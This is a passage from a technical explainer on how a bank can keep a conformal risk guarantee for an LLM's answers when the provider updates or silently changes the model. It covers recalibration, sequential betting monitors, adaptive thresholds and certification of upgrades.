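Artificial Analysis gives both figures for two successive Gemini releases, from November 2025 and February 2026. The last four rows are calculated from the first two, which are rounded to whole points.

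| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 55% |
| Index | 16 | 33 |
| Answered wrongly | 40% | 22% |
| Declined | 4% | 23% |
| Answer rate | 96% | 77% |
| Selective risk | 42% | 29% |

The newer model declined many more questions than its predecessor and gave far fewer wrong answers. Its selective risk fell by about 13 percentage points in three months, while its accuracy fell by only one point.

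The index alone can't show whether an update changed the answer rate. In Artificial Analysis's later results, it rose from 14 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 26 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.7. For every 100 questions, the newer model could have declined 12 that the older one had answered wrongly, which would lower the answer rate by 12 points. It could also have turned 6 wrong answers into right ones, with no change in the answer rate.

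Scores for the same model also change between editions of the results. Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting had an index of 43 and an accuracy of 67% in one edition, and an index of 46 and an accuracy of 68% in a later one. By the same arithmetic, its selective risk fell from 26% to 24%. A two-point gap between models in separate editions is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, but the change between the two Gemini releases is much larger and comes from a single edition.

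A successor can also answer more questions than its predecessor. In *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark that mixes answerable questions with ones that a model should decline, Qwen3-8B declined 36.0% of the answerable questions. Qwen3.5-9B, a model of similar size from the next generation, declined only 5.7%. However, it also declined only 92.5% of the questions it should have declined, while Qwen3-8B declined all of them.

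These figures are only indirect evidence about the bank's threshold. The models decided when to decline, whereas the bank's system compares a confidence score with λ. The published results do not include such scores, so they can't show how many wrong answers would have passed the threshold if the bank had kept it. If Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly declined questions that its predecessor had answered with low confidence scores, the old threshold would already have withheld those answers, and the update would have made little difference to customers.

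If the bank counts the model's own refusals as abstentions, its joint risk can't exceed the share of questions that the model answers wrongly with no threshold. On these questions, that share fell from 40% to 22%, still far above a target of 5%. This upper limit applies only to the evaluator's prompt, because rewording a prompt can change how often a model declines, as Moon found.

### Whether users can tell that the version has changed

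A bank can respond to a model update only if it knows about the update. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model providers and seven hosting services disclose about changes to models already in use. They cite an earlier study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, from 2023, of drift in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Providers often offer both an alias, which points to the version they currently recommend, and a pinned snapshot, which is meant to stay the same. All nine providers offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin, and only two publish a list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. A bank that used this name throughout and never recalibrated would have applied the same threshold to all ten.

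Pinning a snapshot, the obvious precaution, may not keep every part of a model version constant. Providers can change safety filters, hidden instructions or request routing without changing the weights. Numerical precision may also differ between hosts. Together AI states that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish the precision of each model.

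Customers also must trust the provider about which version is running. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders verify that the model behind a name is the one described in its published evaluation. The hosting service Replicate comes closest to solving the problem. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from the content, so a user can later confirm that the deployment has not changed.

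One person scored the providers, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The study covers only what providers disclose about changes, so it shows that a silent update could go unnoticed but not how often one happens. The bank can look for changes by regularly rerunning a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers and scores with earlier runs. This needs no labels, and a difference larger than the usual variation between runs is a warning. An unchanged result is weaker evidence that the model is the same, since an update might affect only questions outside the set.

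Pinning also works only until the provider retires the snapshot, and the date can depend on where the bank buys access. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. Cohere retired one version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Bedrock's date for the same model was eleven months later. Changing hosts can give the bank more time with the old version, but the new host may use different serving settings, and the model would then count as a new version too. Once the last host withdraws the old version, the bank can no longer fall back on it or compare its answers with the successor's.

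### The test that seems to be missing

No published study appears to have certified a threshold on one commercial release and then measured the realized risk of the same threshold on the next. Such a study would directly test whether the guarantee survives an update.

In closely related work, *ConformalGuard* (2026) calibrates thresholds for language models that screen emails, to limit the share of legitimate emails they flag. With Claude Sonnet 4, calibration cut that share from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the system also caught 6.3 percentage points fewer of the emails it should flag. The paper advises users to rescore the calibration examples and recalibrate after any change of model or prompt. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives similar advice, on the grounds that updating an agent after calibration shifts its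 scores. This advice follows from the theory, but it doesn't establish how much risk users take if they don't recalibrate.

The experiment would be simple while both versions were still available. A researcher would use the old version to calibrate a threshold on one set of labelled questions, then run both versions on a second set and count the wrong answers that pass that threshold. With 700 answers and a selective risk near 5%, the standard error would be about 0.8 percentage points, small enough to detect a doubling of the risk.

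A single such test would describe only one update. The failure probability δ does not account for which successor a provider releases. Testing on more questions would estimate that successor's risk more precisely, but only tests of many updates could show how often a threshold kept after an update fails. Even then, past updates might be a poor guide to the next one, because providers do not draw their releases at random from a fixed population.

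## Restoring the guarantee after an update

The bank can restore its guarantee after an update by recalibrating on the new version. The proof for risk-controlling prediction sets then applies however much the new version differs from the old one, because the scores and marks come from the version that customers use. λ\* becomes the new version's lowest safe threshold.

The bank can reuse the same 1,000 calibration questions if nobody has used them to train or choose the new version and customers still ask the same kinds of questions. Until the bank has enough marked answers, it can keep the old version running or use a cautious threshold.

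### What the bank has to mark again

Stored reference answers remain valid after an update, so a program can mark the new version's answers with almost no effort. Human judgements of free-text answers apply only to the wording people judged, so the bank needs new judgements wherever the text has changed.

An automatic grader also needs a new check. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limited their grader's mistakes by marking 100 answers by hand, but that limit holds only for answers like those 100. If the new version gives longer explanations, a grader that counts shared words may reject more correct answers.

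For joint risk, the bank can mark fewer answers without changing the result. With 1,000 questions, α = 5% and δ = 10%, the exact binomial bound allows 40 errors. The marker can start with the highest-scoring answer, work down and stop at the 41st error, because nothing below that point affects the threshold. In the bank's first table, the top 700 answers contained 35 errors and the other 300 contained 165, so the marker would probably stop soon after the 700th answer. The bank would then need about 7,000 human judgements to cover ten releases in nineteen months, the pace of releases behind DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" name.

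If the bank only wants to check whether its old threshold is still safe, it needs to grade only the answers that clear it. The threshold passes if there are at most 40 errors per 1,000 questions. For selective risk, the old threshold is also a reasonable place to start a fixed-sequence test. The bank chose it before seeing the new results, so the order of testing does not depend on them.

### One calibration set for many versions

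Each recalibration has its own failure probability. If the bank recalibrates twelve versions at δ = 10%, each threshold has at most a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the expected number of unsafe thresholds is at most 1.2. To keep the chance of any unsafe threshold among K versions at or below δ, the bank can calibrate each version at δ/K.

With Hoeffding's inequality and 1,000 questions, the margin is 3.4 percentage points for one version and √(ln 120 / 2,000), or 4.9 points, for twelve. The larger margin reduces the number of errors allowed from 16 to 1. With the exact binomial bound, the number falls only from 40 to 33, so correcting for twelve versions is practical with a tight bound.

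The bank would still need this correction if it used new questions for each version, but the failures would be less likely to coincide. If it reuses one set that happens to contain too many easy questions, the thresholds for all twelve versions may be too low.

The bank may not know how many updates to expect. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) uses a schedule for repeated checks that gives the t-th update a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²). These probabilities total at most δ however many updates there are. With the bank's numbers, the exact binomial bound would allow 39 errors for the first version and 28 for the twelfth.

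### Leaks and selection

Reusing the calibration questions fails if the new version was trained on them. This can happen when a developer fine-tunes on customer logs that include them, or when the bank took them from a public benchmark. Suppose the new version has learned the answers to 300 of the 1,000 questions and gets all 300 right. If the bank accepts a threshold with 40 errors, all 40 come from the other 700 questions, so the joint risk on new questions is about 40/700, or 5.7%. A developer can cause a similar problem without training, by reading the wrong answers and rewording the prompt until they disappear.

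Choosing among many prompts or models by their calibration results breaks the guarantee in the same way as choosing among confidence scores. In a related simulation, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026, *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*) tested 100 candidate models, each slightly worse than their rules allowed, and released one if any passed a test with a 5% error rate. This released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced the figure to 3.0%. The simulated candidates' results were independent, but real variants of one model would tend to pass or fail together, so searching among them would usually raise the error rate less.

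As with scores, the bank can avoid this problem by choosing the model on separate questions. If it must use the same questions for choosing and calibrating over several updates, the correction grows quickly, because each release decision affects which model the developers train next. Usama and Qadir therefore correct for every possible history of decisions. With two candidates per update and the option of keeping the old model, there are 3⁴ = 81 histories by the fourth update. Under their schedule, the bank could then allow only 24 errors in 1,000, so it may prefer to pay for new questions.

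### Recalibrating with few labels

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recertified thresholds after fine-tuning two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The models choose from a list of options, and the system answers only when the estimated risk of error is low enough. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one new task after another, kept an update only if it passed a test on held-out questions, and set each task's threshold using 160 labelled questions. The target was a selective risk of 10%, with δ = 10%. The table shows the results after the last task, from one run per model.

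| Task | Qwen3-0.6B: answer rate | Qwen3-0.6B: selective risk | Qwen3-4B: answer rate | Qwen3-4B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 64.5% | 11.6% | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| CLINC150 (customer requests, half outside the listed options) | 44.5% | 4.5% | 67.0% | 3.5% |
| Twitter financial news (20 topics) | 1.2% | 40.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| Banking77 (77 kinds of bank enquiry) | 0% | – | 0% | – |

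Recertification worked well on CLINC150, where a threshold certified only on the original tasks had made the system abstain on everything. The 11.6% error rate on the original tasks is about 30 errors in 258 answers, which is close enough to the target that sampling error could explain the excess.

The Twitter results are harder to explain by chance, at least for the larger model, which got about 6 of 22 answers wrong. Saeed and colleagues conclude that certification on 160 questions is fragile. The way the system assigns questions to tasks may also have contributed. With α = δ = 10%, a threshold needs at least 22 error-free answers to pass, which is 14% of 160 questions. The system answered far fewer than 14% of the Twitter questions, so it may have assigned some of them to another task and applied that task's threshold.

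One way to get by with fewer new labels is to borrow information from less reliable data. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, combine a small real sample with a large auxiliary one of unknown quality. The bank could use its old version's 1,000 scores and marks as the auxiliary sample and mark only 100 of the new version's answers. It would then compute three thresholds:

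1. a strict threshold from the 100 new marks, with a target of 5%;
2. a looser threshold from the same 100 marks, with a target of 7%;
3. a pooled threshold from all 1,100 marks, with a target of 5%.

The bank uses the pooled threshold if it lies between the other two, and otherwise the nearer of those two. The old data make the threshold more precise if the two versions behave alike, and the expected risk can't exceed 7% even if the old data are misleading. For joint risk, a high-probability guarantee at 7% also holds if the bank computes the looser threshold with the exact binomial bound, because the final threshold is never lower than the looser one and raising the threshold never increases joint risk.

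The gain is limited, since 100 marks allow one error at 5% and three at 7%. Bashari and colleagues tested protein structures with targets of 5% and 10%. In one example protein, the system abstained on every part when it used only the real data. With auxiliary data, it accepted 14.4% of the structure at a risk of about 7%. They did not test old calibration results as the auxiliary sample for an updated model.

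### A bet against the threshold

Recalibration covers updates that the bank knows about. The bank can also monitor the answers customers see to catch unannounced updates and changes in the questions. An ordinary test is unsuitable for this because the bank would check the results every day, and each check would add another chance of a false alarm. When Usama and Qadir recomputed an ordinary 95% confidence bound after every five samples, it wrongly approved 33% of updates exactly at the limit, instead of at most 5%.

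*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a test by betting. It works like the bet behind the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, except that the gambler bets that the risk is too high. The gambler starts with one unit of money. After each question, the bank multiplies the money by 1 + ν(L − α), where L is the loss on that question and ν is the stake. A wrong answer shown to a customer increases the money, while a right answer or an abstention reduces it. The bank raises an alarm if the money ever reaches 1/δ.

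If the expected loss never exceeds α, no choice of stakes makes the gambler's money grow on average, so its expected value never exceeds one unit. Suppose δ = 10% and the gambler stops on reaching ten units. The probability of reaching ten is at most 10%, because otherwise the expected value would exceed one. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore also at most 10%, however often the bank checks.

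With α = 5% and a stake of 1.05, each wrong answer doubles the money and each other outcome cuts it by about 5%. Four wrong answers in the first twelve questions would raise the alarm. Smaller increases in risk take longer to detect. Even with the best stake, the average delay is at least ln(1/δ) divided by the expected growth per question in the logarithm of the money.

| Joint risk after the update | Minimum average delay, in questions |
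|---|---|
| 7% | 612 |
| 10% | 112 |
| 20% | 17 |

The bank only needs to mark displayed answers, since an abstention always has a loss of zero. At an answer rate of 70%, it would have to mark about 78 answers to detect a joint risk of 10%.

The bank should restart the bet at every known update. Suppose the old version ran for 1,000 questions at a joint risk of 3.5%, and the gambler kept the stake at 1.05. The gambler's money would have shrunk so much that detecting a rise in risk to 10% would take about 1,460 questions, instead of 112 with a fresh bet. Lowering the stake during safe periods reduces the loss, but some delay remains. The bank could guard against unannounced updates by starting a new bet every month and dividing δ among the bets.

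Timans and colleagues run one bet for each candidate threshold and keep a list of the thresholds whose bets have not raised an alarm. If the list becomes empty, every threshold has failed and the model needs attention. Their guarantee holds over time for each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover the bank if it switches to whichever threshold currently looks best. A threshold may also stay on the list only because the evidence against it is still weak.

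### Lowering the threshold as evidence arrives

In the original Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bet, the money grows when errors are rare, so the bank can use it to show that a threshold is safe. Timans and colleagues describe this version for questions drawn from one distribution. It suits a bank that has just received a new model. The bank can start by abstaining on everything, privately mark the new version's answers, and lower the threshold whenever the next candidate threshold passes.

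For joint risk, the bank needs no correction for the number of candidates or the number of times the data are checked. As in the original proof, it can reach an unsafe threshold only if the bet at λ\* wrongly succeeds, and the chance that this ever happens is at most δ. Kotte cites Xu and colleagues' 2024 anytime-valid risk-controlling prediction sets as closely related to his monitor.

With α = 5% and δ = 10%, a threshold with no errors passes after 45 questions. A threshold with a true joint risk of 2% needs at least 190 questions on average, and one with a true joint risk of 4% needs at least 2,044. The bank could therefore resume answering the easiest questions soon after an update but would need much longer to approach its old answer rate.

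### Machine-made marks

If human marks are too slow or expensive, a language model grader can mark most of the answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) corrects the grader's bias with a small number of true labels. Suppose the grader marks 10,000 answers and finds 6% wrong. On 200 other answers, the grader finds 4% wrong and people find 7% wrong. The corrected estimate is 6% + (7% − 4%) = 9%.

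The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the grader is, because the 200 human marks measure the grader's average mistake. A good grader makes the estimate more precise. If the grader catches 8 of the 14 errors that people find and makes no other mistakes, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 from the human marks alone. The bank would need about 430 human marks to get the same precision without the grader.

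The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average risk since release exceeds an upper bound on the original risk by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so if the two bounds fail with probabilities δ_S and δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested the method on image classification, a telecommunications task and a language model judged by another model, and report that it detects faster and more accurately than earlier monitors.

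The average since release reacts slowly to a late change. If the system ran for 1,000 questions at a risk of 3.5% and an update raised the risk to 10%, the average would take another 300 questions to reach 5%, even if the bank knew every loss exactly. Here too, the bank should restart the monitor after each known update.

Some monitors use no labels. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 ordinary questions followed by 200 from a changed source. One detector accumulated unusual values of the model's confidence. Another compared how often the model chose each option in the last 50 questions with how often it normally did. For Qwen3-4B, the table gives the share of streams in which each detector flagged a complete change, and the average delay.

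| Change in the questions | Confidence | Mix of chosen options |
|---|---|---|
| New subject area | 97%, after 22 questions | 94%, after 10 |
| Requests that fit none of the listed options | 94%, after 70 | 98%, after 10 |
| Different mix of right answers | 0% | 99%, after 36 |
| Options reordered, reworded or added | 8%, after 88 | 64%, after 89 |

On new streams with no change, the confidence detector raised a false alarm in 5% of cases and the other detector did so in 10%, although the intended limit was 5% for both.

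These detectors respond to change whether or not it is harmful, so the bank can't use an alarm to work out which threshold would be safe. Saeed and colleagues responded to alarms by switching to a stricter threshold. On MMLU exam questions, this cut the share of streams with a selective risk above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger. On CLINC150, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model, because the stricter threshold reduced the answer rate from 14% to 5% but increased the selective risk of the remaining answers.

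### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, changes the threshold after every question instead of waiting for an alarm. A later extension by Feldman and colleagues covers general losses. For a system that answers when the score is at least λ, the rule is

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + γ(L_t − α),

where γ is a small step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.0095, and any other outcome lowers it by 0.0005. The threshold therefore stays level when one question in twenty leads to a wrong answer.

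Adding up these steps over T questions gives

average loss = α + (λ_{T+1} − λ_1) / (γT).

This follows from arithmetic and holds for any sequence of questions and any changes of model. If the threshold moves by at most 1 in total, the average joint risk is within one percentage point of the target after 10,000 questions. After 1,000 questions the limit is ten points, which is of little use to a bank with a 5% target. The average also does not show how the errors are spread over time. Because it measures joint risk rather than the error rate among displayed answers, a large share of those answers could still be wrong.

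Kotte tested this method on language models by calibrating on one data set and running the system on another. For extracting names, he went from one collection of news text to two other collections, and for trivia, from TriviaQA to NQ Open. These are the 16 transfers mentioned earlier, in which a fixed threshold missed the 10% target for selective risk 14 times. The adaptive threshold also missed it in 14 transfers with each of seven step sizes, and the runs that met the target abstained on nearly everything. The model stayed the same in these tests, so they are evidence about shift in general and not about model updates.

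The targets were very demanding for these models, which had base error rates of 40% to 84% on the new data. The minimum derived earlier implies that any system that met the target would have had to abstain on at least 33% to 82% of the inputs. The adaptive threshold did much better under milder changes. When Kotte split the data by their original order to imitate gradual change, 4% of configurations missed the target with the adaptive threshold, compared with 60% with a fixed one.

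The adaptive results are in some doubt because Kotte prints the update rule with the opposite sign and writes that a risk above the target lowers the threshold. In his setup, lowering the threshold would make an unsafe system answer more questions. The good results under gradual change suggest that his code may be correct, but they don't prove it, since a system that abstained on every question would also meet the target.

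On the same 16 transfers, a monitor based on betting never exceeded the target. It receives the right answer to every question, including those on which the system abstained, and shows the system's answers only while the evidence supports doing so. The monitor had to abstain far more on these transfers than in other tests where the target was achievable, in which it answered 65% to 97% of inputs.

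Kotte also proves that under arbitrary shift, no method that learns only from the questions it answers can guarantee a bound on selective risk and still answer anything, whatever step size it uses. If the system abstains on everything after a change, it gets no feedback and can't find out when answering would be safe. But if it answers one question and gets it wrong, its selective risk is 100%.

The bank can get the missing feedback from its clerks. When the system abstains, a clerk answers the customer, and the bank can use that answer to mark the model's withheld one. It still has to mark the displayed answers separately. Marks on displayed answers alone are enough to raise an alarm about the current threshold, but lowering the threshold safely requires marks on withheld answers too.

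### Certifying the upgrade itself

Two proposals from 2026 check before release whether an update has made the model worse. Zhang, Wu and Qian divide the test data into groups, such as languages or types of customer, and set a tolerance for each. They replace the old model only if a test shows that the score has not dropped by more than the tolerance in any group.

Their main point is that requiring evidence of safety differs from releasing a model because no test detected harm. With little data, tests can easily miss a bad update. They simulated 32 groups of 512 examples each, with one group's score just beyond the tolerance. Releasing the model unless a test detected harm let the bad model through in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% when release required evidence of safety. Requiring this evidence for every group needs no correction for the number of groups, because a bad model can pass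 only if the group it harms passes.

The method needs a large amount of data. Zhang, Wu and Qian also trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 3 percentage points and only 35 to 37 test images per digit. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality was about 41 points, so they kept the old network in every run, even when further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. The test would need about 6,700 images per digit to approve a network that scored exactly the same as the old one. They have not tried the method on a language model.

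Saeed and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own test for accepting updates. With 80 held-out questions, the test rejected an update of Qwen3-4B for the Twitter task in all three runs, although the update had raised accuracy on those questions by 2.5 to 7.5 points.

The bank cares whether the new version's risk at the kept threshold is at most 5%, and it can often test that directly with the same labels, without comparing the two versions. The comparison is more useful when the bank wants to protect particular groups of customers from getting worse service than before.

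Usama and Qadir avoid labels by checking where the model's decisions changed. Before training, the developer declares which questions the update should affect. Afterwards, the developer runs both versions on other, unlabelled questions and measures how often the decisions differ. Usama and Qadir call this rate leakage. A betting test can certify that leakage is below a chosen limit. If no decisions differ, certifying a 2% limit takes 172 questions.

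The leakage measurements covered language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and used mostly multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions changed 22.1% of its medical decisions and 9.9% of its decisions on other questions, but accuracy on those other questions rose by 1.1 points. Running the original model with the questions batched differently changed 0.7% of its decisions, which is the smallest leakage the test could certify.

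Most ordinary ways of reducing leakage either left too much of it or removed much of the intended change. The method that worked added a training term that kept the model's probabilities close to the old ones on unlabelled questions in the same format as those in use. Updates trained this way could be certified for 5% leakage with a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled questions.

Usama and Qadir count a change only when the model prefers a different option. Before relying on their certificate, the bank would have to adapt it to also count changes from abstention to an answer, as in the earlier bound based on what customers see. The leakage outside the declared area then limits how much the joint risk can rise there. The 5% limit they certified would use up the bank's whole target. With a 2% limit, the joint risk outside the declared area would have to be at most 3% before the update,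 and the bank would still need labelled questions inside the area. The limits add up over successive updates, so four updates at 2% each could change up to 8% of what customers see outside the declared areas.

The method does not yet extend to open-ended chat. Running the same model with different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of its responses, and no update qualified for a certificate. For free-text answers, the bank still needs grades for the new version's responses.
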